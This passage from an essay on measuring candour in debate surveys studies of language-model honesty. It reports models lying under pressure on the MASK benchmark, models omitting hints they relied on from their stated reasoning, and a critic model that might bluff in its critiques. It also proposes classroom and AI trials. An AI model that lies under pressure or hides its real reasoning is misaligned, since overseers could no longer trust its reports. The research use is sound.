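Researchers also have to calculate the score over right and wrong answers together, because almost any confident speaker will score well on right answers and badly on wrong ones. Jiang and colleagues calculated the two separately, and found scores of about 0.10 for moves that ended on the right answer and about 0.50 for moves that ended on a wrong one. They conclude that their models were well calibrated when they moved towards the truth and badly calibrated otherwise. But a model that always reported high confidence would show a similar pattern, scoring 0.06 on its right answers and 0.56 on its wrong ones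 if "high" is counted as 75%. Weighting their scores by how often each kind of move occurred gives 0.27 for GPT-4o and GLM, 0.26 for Claude and 0.24 for Kimi. A model that answered "medium" every time would have scored 0.25, so the confidence reports contained almost no information about who was right.

Some tests of calibration need no answer key. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), models debated identical copies of themselves, so each had an even chance of winning. Their average confidence nevertheless rose from 64.1% to 75.2% during the debate. Even when the researchers told them that their chance was 50%, their average confidence rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. The second error barely changes the Brier score, which would have an expected value of 0.255 instead of 0.25 if every copy stated 57.1%. Small exaggerations should therefore be measured by comparing the stated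 probabilities directly with the true ones.

### Questionnaires about humility

Psychologists more often measure traits, using questionnaires such as the intellectual humility scale that Vazquez and Prinzing gave to Ethics Bowl finalists. Other scales measure a related habit called actively open-minded thinking. The psychologist Jonathan Baron used the term to mean looking as hard for evidence against a favoured conclusion as for evidence for it. People rate how much they agree with statements such as that people should consider evidence that goes against their beliefs.

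These scales are cheap and work for any topic, but students can agree with such a statement without practising it. They may simply know which answer sounds good, as at the Ethics Bowl championship, or they may sincerely endorse the principle and not notice when they break it. The scales are therefore least reliable for comparing programmes that promote humility with programmes that don't, which is the comparison that matters here.

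Vazquez and Prinzing's list of real and invented names avoids part of this problem, and researchers can score it the same way as selectivity. Suppose a student claims to recognise 80% of the real names and 30% of the invented ones before a season of debate, and 70% and 10% after it. She now claims to know less, but the difference between the two rates has risen from 50 points to 60. The list still tests only one narrow kind of overclaiming, when nobody is trying to persuade anyone.

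### Comparing a model's beliefs with its statements

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares what a language model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally, which the debate experiments do not do. Each of its roughly 1,500 test cases pairs a factual proposition, such as that the US poverty rate was 11.4% in 2020, with a prompt that pressures the model to say something false. The prompt might ask for a press statement on behalf of a group that wants poverty to look rare. The researchers also ask the model about the same fact three times in separate, neutral prompts. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions to check that the belief is consistent.

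If the model consistently answers 11.4% but writes 4% in the press statement, it has lied. If it believes the rate was 9% and writes 9%, it is honest but inaccurate. Ren and colleagues do not count a lie when a model evades the question or has no consistent belief.

No model in their main comparison was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. Among ten widely used models, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), which is another reason not to treat accuracy as evidence of candour. Newer models can still score badly on honesty. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reports scores of 55 for Gemma4-26B and 58 for Kimi-K2.5, though GPT-5 scored high.

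MASK's labels are imperfect. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that the benchmark also misses lies, because it tracks one proposition per case and a model may lie about something else. An automatic rater that read whole transcripts often found lies in cases that MASK labels honest. The paper accepts that this matters less for comparing models, which is how a study of debate formats would use the benchmark.

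MASK would need two changes before it could measure candour in a debate. First, it should test the factual claims in a speech, such as what a health plan would cost, but not the speaker's position on the motion, because arguing an assigned side doesn't deceive anyone about the speaker's opinion. Second, it should count omissions, which it excludes by design. A debater who knows of a damaging study and doesn't mention it would currently count as honest, although candour requires her to disclose it.

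*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six kinds of pressure. One of them, "doubling down", already suits debate. In it, the model has said something false and must either repeat it or take it back, and a debater faces the same choice when an opponent catches an error.

Results from one setting may not carry over to another. *Lies We Can See* also had 12 models play the impostor in a game of deception. Gemma4-26B won 36.5% of its games and Kimi-K2.5 won 66.7%, though their honesty scores on MASK were similar. The game rewards skill at deceiving when the rules require it, while MASK measures how readily a model lies under pressure. A debate format could affect a model's skill at deceiving without affecting its readiness to lie, or the reverse.

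### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

A speaker can pass all these tests and still hide her real reasons. For example, a head teacher who wants year-round schooling to save money, but argues only that pupils forget what they learned over long holidays, hides her motive without lying about the facts.

Researchers have studied this problem closely in language models that write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. In a common test, researchers add a hint to the question, such as a suggestion that the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint influenced it, and an honest account of its reasoning would mention the hint. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Yanda Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models mentioned such hints less than 20% of the time when they had relied on them.

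*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three conditions for stated reasoning to be faithful, meaning it reflects how the model reached its answer. The reasoning must be enough to determine the answer and include everything in the question that affected the answer, and changing the reasoning must change the answer. A hint that affected the answer but isn't mentioned in the reasoning breaks the second condition. To test the third, researchers can insert a mistake into the reasoning or replace it with meaningless filler, two of the methods described in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026). If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the reasoning it wrote.

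*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes a test that would also work on people. The researcher asks which factor was decisive, changes that factor, and checks whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. For example, one could tell a random half of a group of head teachers that the government will take back any savings from year-round schooling. If support is much lower in that half than in the other, money was a reason for many of them, even if they had said they were concerned about pupils forgetting what they learned over long holidays. The comparison reveals the group's motives but not those of any individual.

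Readable reasoning is therefore weak evidence of faithful reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. It also notes that reasoning tends to be more faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem. *Lie to Me* (2026) also treats faithfulness as dependent on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a model that passes a faithfulness test on hard maths may fail one on a question it finds easy.

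Researchers could catch bluffs by looking for cases where DeepMind's critic found no error in its private reasoning but announced one in its critique. Such a mismatch would be strong evidence of a bluff, but a match would be weaker evidence of candour, because a model trained to win might start rationalizing its objections in its private reasoning too.

### A trial that could settle it

Researchers could test whether classroom controversy, in which students switch sides and write a joint report, teaches candour better than competitive debate. They could recruit 105 school classes and randomly assign 35 to each format and 35 to study the same material without debating. Random assignment avoids self-selection, and assigning whole classes keeps students from learning the other format's rules from classmates.

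After the students have practised for a term, the main test of their candour should be a task that is the same for everyone and has no opponent, judge or points for conceding. Comparing how they behave in their final debates would largely measure the effect of their instructions, since students told to agree will concede more.

A month later, each student advises a stranger who has to choose between two answers to a factual question. The student earns a small bonus if the stranger picks answer A. She first reads eight facts, four of which count against A, and privately estimates how likely A is to be right. The researchers pay her for the accuracy of this estimate, as at the university tournaments. She also marks the facts she thinks count against A. Then she writes her advice and tells the stranger how sure she is.

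The 100 pairs of true and false statements that Carro and colleagues wrote for their experiments would be a good source of questions. The researchers would know the right answer, what evidence each student had seen and what she made of it. Two results would then measure candour directly:

- *Overclaiming* is her public confidence in A minus her private confidence. If she privately puts A at 60% and tells the stranger 90%, she overclaims by 30 points.
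- *Disclosure* is the share of the facts she marked as damaging that she passes on. If she marked three and mentions one, her score is a third.

Raters who don't know which format a student practised should score the advice. A Brier score for the private estimates would show whether the students had become better informed. If a format improves that score but doesn't change how much students overclaim, it has taught them to reason better but not more candidly.

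The number of classes comes from a rough calculation. If 40% of students from competitive debate mention the most damaging fact, the researchers would need about 385 students in each format to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%, assuming students are independent. But classmates resemble one another. With classes of 24 and a modest correlation of 0.05 within each class, they would need about 830 students, or 35 classes, in each format.

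In a version for AI, researchers would train copies of one model under different debate rules, with several runs for each set of rules because results vary between runs. They would ask each copy for its beliefs in a fresh conversation, then give it MASK-style prompts and hint tests unrelated to debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* lists the effect of debate training on deception as a subject for future work. It would be especially useful to know whether a critic that learned to bluff in maths debates also bluffs when a user asks an ordinary question.

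The private questions could change the result. A student who has just written down "60%" may hesitate to tell a stranger "90%". The researchers could check this by skipping the private questions for a random third of each class and seeing whether those students disclose fewer of the four damaging facts than the rest.
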